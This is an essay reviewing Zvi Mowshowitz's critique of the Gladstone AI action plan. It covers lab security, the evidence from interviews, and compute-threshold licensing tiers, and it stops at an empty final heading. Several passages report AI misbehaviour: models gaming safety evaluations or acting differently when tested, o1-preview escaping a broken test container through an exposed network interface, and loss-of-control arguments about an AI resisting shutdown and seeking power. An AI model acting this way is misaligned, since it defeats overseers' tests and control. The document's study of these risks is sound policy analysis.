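# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Gladstone AI action plan

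## The Gladstone report and the review

In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed a plan for preventing catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, which Gladstone AI, a small company, wrote for the US State Department. He concluded that the danger is real, but that the report does not prove it to an informed sceptic. He thought the plan was well structured, and his one major objection was that its example limits on computing power are much too strict.

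### Who wrote the report, and for whom

Gladstone AI was a four-person firm that briefed government employees on AI. Its founders, Mark Beall and the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, also wrote the report. The Harris brothers had earlier built and sold an AI start-up. Beall had been the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the Thunderbird School of Global Management's profile *Mark Beall*.

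The brothers trace their alarm to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was far larger and far more capable than its predecessor, and they took this as a sign that labs could keep improving their systems largely by making them bigger. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that GPT-3 gave them a "slope" and a "y-intercept". They checked the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, left their company, and began briefing security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

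In Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers recalled that officials at the early briefings agreed the risk was serious but said it was another department's job to deal with it. In late 2021 the pair found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to that list. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The department did not answer when Time asked what it had decided.

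An undated State Department notice, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*, is probably that tender, though it does not name Gladstone. In it, the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund invites American companies, universities and non-profits to propose an assessment of the security risks of advanced AI, covering both intentional and accidental harm. The Gladstone report divides the risks in much the same way.

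The accounts differ on dates, but the discrepancies are minor. Time dates the contract to November 2022, while a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* says the department commissioned the work in October. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, count thirteen months of work, which is shorter than the time between either date and 26 February 2024, when they delivered the report.

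In those months they talked to more than two hundred people: officials from the three governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security experts, and staff of the leading AI companies. The company staff's accounts became the most striking part of the report. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that they had also sought out sceptics. They held workshops at which government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

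The first page carries a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Mowshowitz calls it a "government-backed report", which is a little generous because the government paid for the work but did not endorse it. Gladstone also had a commercial interest in some of the advice. The action plan recommends that the government spend heavily on teaching officials about AI, which, as Time pointed out, was Gladstone's business. However, Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders had set up the firm to be independent of the big technology companies and of groups with an ideological slant.

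### The dangers, and some terms

The plan deals with two dangers. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI for mass harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control is an AI system acting against human wishes in a way that people can no longer stop. The plan connects loss of control with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. It warns that training might give such a system goals that its makers did not intend, which alignment research tries to prevent. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the companies building the most advanced general-purpose AI. According to the plan, competition among them increases both dangers by pushing them to spend on capability at the expense of safety and security.

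Harris and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of very large harm, up to and including human extinction. Existential risk is only the extreme end of that range. Their executive summary does not say how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, so Mowshowitz borrows a threshold he attributes to Anthropic of a thousand or more deaths, or at least $200 billion in damage. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still think a catastrophe on that scale is quite likely.

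Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Mowshowitz uses an estimate of 2.1×10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was among the strongest models when he wrote. The Gladstone AI action plan sorts models into tiers mainly by training compute, with heavier duties for higher tiers and a ban on training models in the top tier.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, which is called releasing open weights, anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can undo the release.

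### The five lines of effort

The authors divide their recommendations into five groups of government actions, or "lines of effort":

1. Over the next one to three years the executive branch would put interim safeguards in place. It would create an AI Observatory to watch the field, impose a first set of "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards on developers, form a task force to oversee them, and tighten controls on chips and the rest of the supply chain.
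2. The government would prepare itself for AI incidents, with working groups across departments, training for officials, a system of warning signs, and contingency plans for particular scenarios.
3. It would pay for research into AI safety, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and would write safety and security standards for developers.
4. Congress would turn the interim safeguards into lasting law. A new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), would license the development and deployment of advanced AI, and a liability regime would settle who answers for the damage, in civil and in criminal court. This line also includes emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.
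5. The United States would carry the same safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to check that countries comply, and would control the supply chain jointly with its allies.

The first line of effort is meant to buy time for the others, so the order matters. Edouard Harris summarised the plan to VentureBeat as stabilising the present situation, improving safety and security, and then building the legal frameworks needed to scale AI up safely. The plan would therefore allow more powerful systems to be built once certain conditions are met.

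"Defense in depth" means relying on several overlapping controls, so that no single failure is fatal. If the licensing agency misjudged a model, the warning system and the contingency plans would still be in place. Harris and colleagues want a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes are severe and irreversible, and nobody knows how likely they are. Much of Mowshowitz's disagreement is about how wide that margin should be.

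They express that margin as a breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current best from scratch. The term echoes nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce the material for a bomb. A longer timeline gives the government more warning. As an illustration, they work out rules under which matching GPT-4 would take eighteen months on worst-case assumptions. They expect regulators to choose their own thresholds and revise them as the technology changes, and they concede that some of their recommendations may be flawed and need vetting by specialists.

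### How the report reached the public

Gladstone published the report on 11 March 2024. Time had obtained a copy in advance and ran an exclusive the same day, with a headline about an "extinction-level" threat. The phrase is the authors' own, and the article says that AI could pose such a threat in the worst case. The executive summary instead compares AI mainly to weapons of mass destruction. Outside the bibliography, it mentions extinction once, in the footnote that defines catastrophic risk. Most of the summary is about agencies, licences, research money and export controls.

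Time did report the policy in some detail. Its article led with the most drastic proposals, a legal limit on the computing power used in training and a possible ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, with prison for some offenders. It also quoted Greg Allen, a Washington analyst who thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the computing limit. The article noted that Beall had already left Gladstone to start a super PAC (a political spending group) for AI safety.

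The State Department did not respond to several requests for comment from Time, but a department official confirmed to CNN that it had commissioned the report and stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. Matt Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, also cites a White House spokesperson, who pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and said the administration would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. Neither took a position on any of the five lines of effort in the remarks Egan quotes.

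VentureBeat then went through the plan line by line. Krietzberg (2024) read the whole document for TheStreet and reported split reactions in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. Many people dismissed the report for lack of evidence, while others welcomed it because it gave the government something to do. He interviewed David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Bader thought AGI was a long way off and saw plenty of hype. Although he did not share the belief about AGI that a good part of the plan rests on, he found value in all five lines of effort and singled out the idea of securing the supply chain. He doubted that any government could carry out the international part.

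Accounts of the report's length differ. Time reported that the State Department received 247 pages. Mowshowitz first counted 285, then 284 in his review, or 161 without the acknowledgements and references. Krietzberg put it at nearly 300. None of them explains the difference, but Gladstone may have added to the document between delivery and release.

### How the review is built

Mowshowitz is a former professional *Magic: The Gathering* player who has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which he describes as primarily about AI, with a long news roundup and several other posts each week. He considers himself a journalist, and he warns readers that he works too fast to check every fact. He had worried about catastrophic risk from AI for years before the report came out, and says in the review that he "already mostly agreed" with its picture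 of the danger. His objections carry some weight because he was so sympathetic to the report's concerns.

The report came out in a busy week, and in *AI #55*, his roundup for that week, Mowshowitz put off covering it until he could give it proper attention. His review appeared on the forum LessWrong on 21 March. He seems to have written parts of it before he had the full text. In the middle of the post he says that the actual proposals must be in the detailed document, that he has requested a copy as a member of the media, and that he does not know whether Gladstone will send one. There he relies on Time's article for what Gladstone wants to forbid. Elsewhere in the post he cites numbered sections and reproduces charts from the full report, so he evidently received a copy and left the earlier passage unchanged.

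The first half of the review follows the opening chapter of the report. Mowshowitz discusses weaponization and loss of control, asks who might cause a catastrophe, and then examines the report's replies to the usual objections to regulation: that the labs can regulate themselves, that rules would cost America its lead, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and that there is nothing to worry about. He wishes the report had also answered other objections, chiefly that governments regulate badly and that large companies may end up steering the regulator.

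The second half of the review covers the remedies, but not in the report's order. Mowshowitz begins with the licensing regime in the fourth line of effort, because he reads the interim safeguards of the first line as mostly the same system introduced sooner. He then turns to the international proposals, and ends with the observatory, the training of officials and the research funding. He largely accepts these last three, with some doubt about whether the government can carry them out.

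In both halves, Mowshowitz raises the question of "price", his word for how strict and burdensome a rule is, as distinct from whether it is the right kind of rule. The Gladstone report says that most AI work poses no catastrophic risk and should go ahead freely. He replies that, in that case, its thresholds are too low. He thinks the effect on competitiveness depends almost entirely on where the thresholds are set. With the report's example thresholds, he expects grave harm to the American industry, with development moving abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. With his own higher thresholds, he expects very little harm, except to future models that might be dangerous. He advises seeking agreement on the structure while negotiating the thresholds.

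## The evidence of danger and whom it could persuade

The Gladstone report's case for government action rests on the two dangers, the race between the labs, and the labs' weak security, which could let a hostile state steal a model and turn it against the United States. Mowshowitz accepted nearly all of this but objected to the evidence.

### Weaponization and loss of control

Weaponization is the easier danger to picture. Egan cites the authors' example of someone who types a command to crash the North American electric grid untraceably and gets an answer good enough to work. Their other examples include drone swarms, mass disinformation and the misuse of biology. Mowshowitz thought these concerns were well founded. People disagree about particular scenarios and about whether AI will help defenders as much as attackers, but most accept that there is some risk.

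Loss of control is more disputed. The argument is that a capable enough system, almost whatever its goal, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. For similar reasons, it may seek money, computing power or influence. If its makers had intended a different goal, they might discover the mistake only when they could no longer correct it. The Gladstone AI action plan concedes that nobody has direct evidence of how likely this is, so it relies on theory. Mowshowitz thought that the plan's explanation was sound but understated the problem, because it describes what happens "in the absence of countermeasures" without saying how hard countermeasures would be to find.

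He also thought they had missed a way humans could lose control even if alignment succeeds. Suppose the labs learn to build systems that do what their owners want. A company that waits for a human to approve every decision will then lose business to one that does not. Many owners will tell their systems to gather money or power for them, and a few people will set an AI free because they think it deserves freedom, or for fun. His argument rests on the view that it would be unnatural for a less capable thing to control a more capable one indefinitely, so the burden of proof lies with those who expect it. If he is right, the alignment research that the plan would fund is not enough. But this argument is also theoretical, and a sceptic who rejects the standard one will probably reject it too.

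### What lab employees told Gladstone

The interviews were the part of the report that could have added new evidence. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes several. One employee complained of a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, although it expected to build one soon. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that people at the frontier compared their work to Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger encourages the next.

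Mowshowitz singled out a story about a lab that tested newly enhanced AI agents with no monitoring or controls, even though its staff did not understand the agents' abilities well. He thought the practice was terrible, though the danger at the time was probably minimal. He was less impressed by an employee's claim, reported by Egan, that publishing the weights of one next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy". He expected this to be wrong unless the model was unreleased and much more capable than GPT-4.

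Many of the complaints were about security. In a passage that Perrigo quotes, the action plan says that many of the labs' own technical staff privately thought their defences could not withstand a sustained campaign of theft by a skilled attacker, and that such thefts would probably succeed without government help, "if they have not already". The Harris brothers told The Washington Times (2024) that employees took their laptops to Starbucks to work and that some ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. They also said that staff at one lab joked that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did. Mowshowitz thought that everyone involved should be ashamed and should fix the problems.

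A security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared. The brothers found this baffling, but Mowshowitz reasoned similarly. Nobody had reported a stolen model turning up, and he doubted that every thief would have kept quiet, so he presumed that nobody had seriously tried. The brothers reply that a state has no reason to show off what it has stolen. That seems right for an intelligence service but less so for criminals, who would want to sell the model or ransom it.

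### The estimates for 2024

Gladstone also privately asked experts at the frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. As Egan notes, Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

Mowshowitz found these numbers reasonable as odds of a catastrophe, though he would have called them crazily high as odds of human extinction within a year. He put his own estimate near the low end of the range if a catastrophe meant Anthropic's threshold of a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage. He would not have bet against such an event at 26 to 1, a probability of just under 4%.

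Mowshowitz saw that the answers depend heavily on how the effects are defined. An election swung by AI might count as global and irreversible even if no one died, while an attack that did $200 billion in damage might be neither. The people who answered 4% and 20% may have had different events in mind.

No AI catastrophe on Anthropic's scale is known to have happened in 2024, but this hardly tests the lower estimate, because a 4% forecast implies a 96% chance of a quiet year. Suppose a reader initially gives equal odds to that forecast and to the view that the risk is negligible. After one quiet year, the reader should still give the 4% forecast a 49% chance of being right. A 20% forecast would fall only to 44%. If the yearly risk stayed the same, it would take about five quiet years to bring the 20% forecast down to a one-in-four chance of being right, and about 27 years for the 4% forecast.

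It is also unclear how literally to take figures like these. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people in a lab can use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

### Why a sceptic need not update

Mowshowitz's central criticism is that the evidence may be selective. Gladstone talked to about two hundred people, and he counted three who made alarming statements about whether the labs were prepared to keep control of their systems. Gladstone does not say how many people it asked about this or what the rest answered. A sceptic can fairly assume that these three were the most worried and were voicing their biggest concerns. If the other 197 thought things were fine, three worried people would not be so bad.

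An informed sceptic also already knew that some lab employees were frightened. Two hundred conversations would probably turn up a few of them whether the labs were reckless or careful, so finding them is only weak evidence of recklessness. Mowshowitz knew from other sources that many employees had these concerns and that the labs were not taking sufficient precautions, but he complained that the report did not show this. He thought the report could still be useful to people new to the subject, who might take the arguments more seriously in a government-backed document.

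The criticism is logically right, but the figure of 197 is too harsh on Gladstone. The two hundred included officials, cloud providers and academics, most of whom could not have known what precautions a lab was taking. If only thirty were lab employees, three worried employees would be a tenth of the relevant witnesses. Gladstone did not publish the number of lab employees either.

The interviews show hints of bias in both directions. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team had spoken to executives and capabilities researchers at the labs as well as safety staff. But he also described the project to Perrigo as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers' concerns, which suggests that worried researchers were the most eager to talk. However, many of them thought they would lose their influence at work if they went public, and others with the same fear may have said nothing at all.

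Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the percentage of those asked who thought their lab was unprepared, and other evidence "more difficult to fake or slant". Gladstone could have asked every lab employee it met the same questions and published counts of the answers by role, without naming anyone.

The brothers' next report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), comes closer to this by stating how many people one of its estimates rests on. The brothers discussed the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at everything, with twelve current or former lab researchers. Typical estimates ran from 10% to 80%, and the brothers saw no noticeable difference between people with and without a financial interest in a lab. Twelve people are too few to establish that there is no difference, and the brothers do not explain how they chose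 them.

A survey by MIT and the University of Queensland is more systematic. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports the headline result as a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers ran three rounds, collected the answers anonymously and published them only in aggregate, to limit the influence of private interests. This largely removes the problem of hand-picked quotations, but the survey still measures opinion, and it does not show what share of a lab's staff think their own employer is unprepared.

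### Lab security since 2024

The proportion of people who say something matters less for facts than for opinions. One well-placed witness may be enough to show that a lab had a security flaw, provided that someone can check the story. Harris and Harris quote a former OpenAI researcher who knew of two such flaws. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off its servers undetected. The researcher said that managers had known for months and done nothing. OpenAI replied, in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security.

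The brothers also toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. The details are redacted, so outsiders cannot check them.

People who had no part in Gladstone's work have made similar complaints about the labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired after he criticised its security in an internal memo, wrote under his own name in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the labs measured themselves against "random tech startups". Greg Allen, the Washington analyst who had doubted the computing limit, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked the chipmaker Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

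Harris and Harris acknowledge that security has improved somewhat, but call it "completely inadequate" against a nation state. They now write that, according to lab insiders, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. In the 2024 passage quoted above, they wrote only that this might have happened. There is now good evidence that the labs' defences are weak, and a sceptic about extinction should accept that. The claim of regular theft still rests mainly on unnamed insiders.

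### Safety tests that a model can game

The report warned regulators not to rely heavily on evaluations, the tests that developers use to look for dangerous abilities in a model, and that warning has held up especially well. A developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust the model to pass, and Perrigo explains that teaching a model to hide dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour. Someone with "direct knowledge" of one lab thought the lab was adjusting its models in this way. Even an honest test can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out.

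The Gladstone plan also warned that a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Mowshowitz agreed, and already saw signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He noted that models learn from human writing, which is full of people who know they are being tested and do what it takes to pass. He wanted evaluators to be independent of the developers and to keep changing the tests.

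Harris and Harris give a later example of a gamed test. OpenAI's o1-preview had to recover a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment, but a bug stopped the container from starting. The model scanned the network, found an interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. It took a shortcut that its testers had not foreseen, which is different from hiding an ability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026), reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

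The independence Mowshowitz asked for is still missing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with those companies.

### The objections that the report answers

The Gladstone action plan grants that self-regulation is better than nothing but argues that the race between the labs makes it insufficient. Mowshowitz thought the plan answered the objection well, and added that some companies, such as Meta and Mistral, had all but announced that they would be irresponsible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later explained the economics as they apply to security. A company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems, and it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on protection.

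The authors answer the objection that regulation would end America's lead by arguing that most AI companies would hardly notice the rules. They accept that a lab should slow down if it moves fast only by ignoring the danger to everyone else. They also argue that better security protects the lead, since a rival who can steal a model does not need to build one. Mowshowitz agreed, provided the thresholds are much higher than in the report's example. He observed that builders also have to spend time and money making sure that a bridge will not fall down.

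Edouard Harris went further in The Washington Times, saying that "we have no margin, we have no leadership" because others routinely steal American work. He overstates the case if the thefts are less common than he believes. He also leaves out what Chinese labs can do by themselves. A year later, Harris and Harris called those labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage".

Some critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. The authors answer that the government can deal with both, in proportion to the threat. Mowshowitz replies that one could make the same argument against doing almost anything, and that nobody can work for social justice when they are dead. He finds nothing in the plan that would make the other problems worse. This is convincing about the plan's contents, but officials and legislators have limited time, and neither he nor the authors show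 that the plan would take none of it from other problems.

The report is least persuasive to people who think there is no danger. It names two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who consider the existential risk very low, and replies that other prominent researchers disagree. Mowshowitz dismissed this as competing arguments from authority, which give the reader nothing useful. He was more patient with the related objection that progress would soon stall. The authors replied that the labs' own engineers expected it to continue, and he accepted this as a reason for narrow rules that would do little harm if the engineers were wrong. The engineers were right about the progress. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" in the past year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research.

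### The objections that it leaves out

Mowshowitz thought the strongest objection missing from the report was that governments regulate badly. Interest groups rewrite a careful proposal before it passes, agencies implement it poorly, and later changes make it worse and are hard to undo. A related objection is regulatory capture, in which large companies use their lawyers and lobbyists to eventually turn a law to their advantage, even if it hurts them at first. RAND, a research organisation that studied security rules for AI developers, likewise warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms.

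He accepted both points and proposed testing whether the law that would actually result is better than no law. He admitted that it often is not, but thought that plans like Gladstone's clearly pass, because the alternative is unacceptable and their designers had these problems in mind.

That answer is too quick, because having no law is unacceptable only if the danger is large, which Mowshowitz says the report fails to show a sceptic. Even a reader who accepts the danger needs some reason to think that a botched law would reduce it, since a law can be worse than nothing. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticised a proposed federal framework on these grounds. If Congress overrode state AI laws before anyone had developed the tests and trained the assessors that the framework relied on, it would remove the state rules with nothing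 yet in place to replace them.

Mowshowitz has a better argument elsewhere in the review, where he answers people who want to wait until more is known. Governments can now regulate a few large targets, namely chips, data centres and very expensive training runs. If they wait until dangerous models are everywhere, they will have to police every device that can run one, and will probably do so in a panic. Someone who distrusts government should like that even less. This is a good reason to prefer a narrow law now to a sweeping one later, but only for readers who already expect dangerous models to arrive. It also doesn't address regulatory capture, because a handful of very large companies may find it especially easy to influence a regulator that oversees only them.

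## Licences and limits set by training compute

Mowshowitz wants a narrow law governing chips, data centres and very expensive training runs. The Gladstone plan's licensing system takes roughly that form, and he thought tiers were "the only way a sane system could operate". He objected to the compute thresholds at which the tiers start, because they determine how many developers need a licence and which models nobody may train.

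### How a licence would work

Before training a model, a developer would tell FAISA, the proposed licensing agency, how much computing power it planned to use. That figure would place the model in one of four tiers. In the lowest tier, developers could mostly carry on as they do now. In the middle two, they would need FAISA's permission to train the model and to deploy it, with stricter conditions in the higher tier. These conditions would cover how the developer trains, monitors and releases the model, and how it protects the weights from theft. The law would forbid training runs in Tier 4, the highest.

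A model also enters Tier 3 if it scores 70% on the MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. This could catch a model that is more capable than its compute suggests. However, only developers of Tier 2 models would have to run the exam, so a Tier 1 model that could reach 70% would be missed. A developer just under the Tier 3 threshold would also have a reason to train its model to score 69%.

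Developers could also enter Tier 3 voluntarily. The plan would make them liable for harm done by their models, and accepting Tier 3 duties would give them some protection from that liability. Mowshowitz saw this as a possible alternative to very low thresholds, since a developer could decide whether its model was dangerous and pay for the harm if it was wrong.

According to Time, FAISA could raise the limit on training compute once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. A ban on training above the highest threshold was also meant to ease competition between developers and slow the improvement of chips.

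Mowshowitz found the duties mostly reasonable, provided they start at the right level. He thought people who object to this kind of system are really objecting to any rule that applies before harm has happened.

### Where the tiers start

The table gives the training compute, in FLOP, at which each tier begins, and shows where two OpenAI models would fall.

| | Gladstone's example | Mowshowitz's version |
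|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Tier 3 | 10^24 | 10^25, more likely 10^26 |
| Tier 4 (training forbidden) | 10^25 | 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |
| GPT-3.5 (roughly 2–3×10^24) | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| GPT-4 (estimated at 2.1×10^25) | Tier 4 | Tier 3 if that starts at 10^25, Tier 2 if it starts at 10^26 |

The plan describes the leak of a Tier 3 model as irreversible and a possible risk to national security. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody could undo a leak, but doubted it would do much harm. GPT-3.5 falls a little under halfway through the example's Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale. He thought publishing its weights in March 2024 would not be "that big a deal", and that a year later it would hardly matter because better models would be available.

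His point was well supported, because open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, so guarding it as a national security asset would have achieved little. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned about human extinction, told a US government consultation that the open model Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, appeared to be competitive with GPT-3.5.

Mowshowitz thought one could argue that a leak of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous. He still expected Tier 3 to start at 10^26, because he saw no way to stop models as good as GPT-4 from becoming generally available before long. President Biden's executive order on AI already required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Mowshowitz moved Tier 2 up to 10^24 to keep it below the new Tier 3, and gave no other reason.

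His threshold differs most from the example's on the ban, by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. On his reading, a ban at 10^25 would outlaw GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and, only just, Inflection-2, a model from the start-up Inflection. He presumed that it would outlaw Claude 3 too. The government would then have to withdraw models that people were already using, or let their owners keep them and have a permanent monopoly. He did not claim that the existing models were perfectly safe, and would not have put the odds of their being safe at 99.99% if their weights were public for years. But he thought a ban at this level needed much stronger evidence. For the next generation, such as GPT-5, he could at least imagine a sensible case that the world was not ready, so he put the lowest realistic ban at 10^27. He thought that even 10^28 would be a lot to ask.

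Other people who want a hard cap have picked similar numbers. The essay Keep the Future Human uses 10^27 operations of training compute as its example. It adds a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model, while Gladstone's and Mowshowitz's tiers don't measure the compute used to run one.

### Whether GPT-4 was above the line

Time and Mowshowitz describe the ban differently. Time reported that the example limit was just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Gemini, but Mowshowitz's figure of 10^25 is less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The plan's executive summary gives no figure for the ban. Edouard Harris's comment on the review does not resolve the difference either, because he quoted Time's sentence with approval but also called Mowshowitz's summary accurate except on a different point.

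Time's account and Mowshowitz's number can be reconciled in at least two ways. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so the plan may have used a lower estimate. Or Time may have meant the plan's interim fallback, which Mowshowitz describes as a voluntary pause at 10^26. He used the chart of tiers in the full report, so his number is probably right for the licensing system. If Time was right, the complaint that the plan would outlaw existing models is wrong, but the ban would still have stopped the next generation, and its threshold would still have been far below 10^27.

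### Eighteen months to equal GPT-4

Harris and colleagues based their compute thresholds on the breakout timeline, not on how dangerous they judged each size of model to be. They expect the officials who write contingency plans to say how much warning they need. In the example, those officials get eighteen months before anyone could match GPT-4.

Spreading 2.1×10^25 operations over eighteen months (about 4.7×10^7 seconds) takes about 4.4×10^17 operations a second. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in early 2024, might manage 4×10^14 useful operations a second in a long training run, about 40% of its rated maximum, so roughly 1,100 of them would be enough. With twice as many chips, the run would take only nine months.

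Many companies could obtain 1,100 chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter that the software company Databricks trained its open model DBRX on about 3,072 H100s in two months for around $10 million. At the rate assumed above, those chips would have reached GPT-4's total training compute in about six and a half months. To guarantee eighteen months, regulators would have had to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and even smaller ones if the worst case allowed for better algorithms.

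A lab that may legally train a model at 10^26, and has the chips to do so in a hundred days, could match GPT-4 in three weeks. With a limit of 10^27 and the same hundred days, it would take two days. Mowshowitz is therefore rejecting the eighteen-month goal as well as the numbers derived from it, but he never says what breakout timeline he would accept. Perhaps he would answer that nobody needs warning of another GPT-4, which is plausible, but then he needs to say which model people would need warning of.

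### Examples that readers take for proposals

Mowshowitz read the tiers as Gladstone's demands, as had Ben Brooks, an AI policy specialist whom he praised for actually reading the document before criticising it. Edouard Harris replied under the review on LessWrong that both men were mistaken, because all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". He said that the report contained several disclaimers to this effect, and that the numbers showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds under the plan's principles. The field was moving so fast, he wrote, that any particular number might soon be out of date, which was also why the plan gave the agency so much freedom to write its own rules.

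Mowshowitz accepted the correction and was sorry to have missed the point. He advised putting the warning everywhere a reader might see one of the numbers alone, though he expected people to treat an example as a proposal anyway. He thought that was partly fair, and that authors should choose examples they would be willing to enact today. He kept his own numbers, which he called about as low as was realistic without much stronger evidence of serious trouble ahead.

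Harris is right about the text, but the disclaimer weakens the criticism less than he suggests. The authors chose the eighteen months and the worst-case assumptions, and anyone who adopts those and calculates correctly will arrive at strict limits. If the result was unacceptable, a second example with a shorter timeline would have helped readers see what they would be giving up.

### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

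Several readers of the review pointed out that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a limit that stops dangerous models today may let them through later. One reader argued that governments would probably never lower a threshold once they had set it. A suitable limit might therefore have to exclude GPT-4 from the start, even though that would look absurdly strict. Another added that a legal limit on compute would push developers to find ways to use less of it, which would make compute a worse measure of danger.

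The Gladstone action plan concedes, in a passage quoted by Time, that it "could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power. It suggests that the agency might look into blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but admits that this could hurt American industry and prove unworkable. Its examples of worrying research done outside the big labs include FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out a central step in language models, and AutoGPT, a program that lets a model work through a task by itself. Mowshowitz understood the motive for such controls but thought the plan pushed too far.

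How fast the limits loosen depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate held from March 2024 to December 2026, training a model of the same ability would take about 140 times fewer operations. A model that took 10^26 operations in March 2024 would take about 7×10^23 in December 2026, which is below even Mowshowitz's Tier 2. A model as capable as GPT-4 would take about 1.5×10^23. One as capable as GPT-3.5 would fall into the example's Tier 1, where nobody has to run the MMLU exam.

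Gladstone's stricter numbers would not have lasted either. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer staying just under 10^25 FLOP could, by December 2026, train a model that would have taken about 1.4×10^27 in March 2024, which is more than Mowshowitz's lowest ban. At that rate, the gap between his ban and the one in the example equals two and a half to four years of progress. That time is valuable if the government uses it to prepare, but the difference is smaller than a factor of a thousand makes it seem.

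This is an extrapolation, and the true rate could be quite different. A strict limit might slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas.

Mowshowitz accepted this risk because he did not think the world could bear the measures needed to save itself if superintelligence were coming very soon with "only roughly current levels of compute" and would by default end in catastrophe. His thresholds therefore depend on the really dangerous models needing far more computing power than GPT-4, which looks unlikely if efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, less than five times GPT-4's estimated total, would achieve as much in December 2026 as about 1.4×10^28 did in March 2024. That is above even the threshold he considered more likely for a ban. A ban at 10^25 would still have been as harmful as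 he feared, so this doesn't show that he should have backed one. But if efficiency has grown that fast, a licensing system built on his numbers would by now miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

### Compute thresholds in current law

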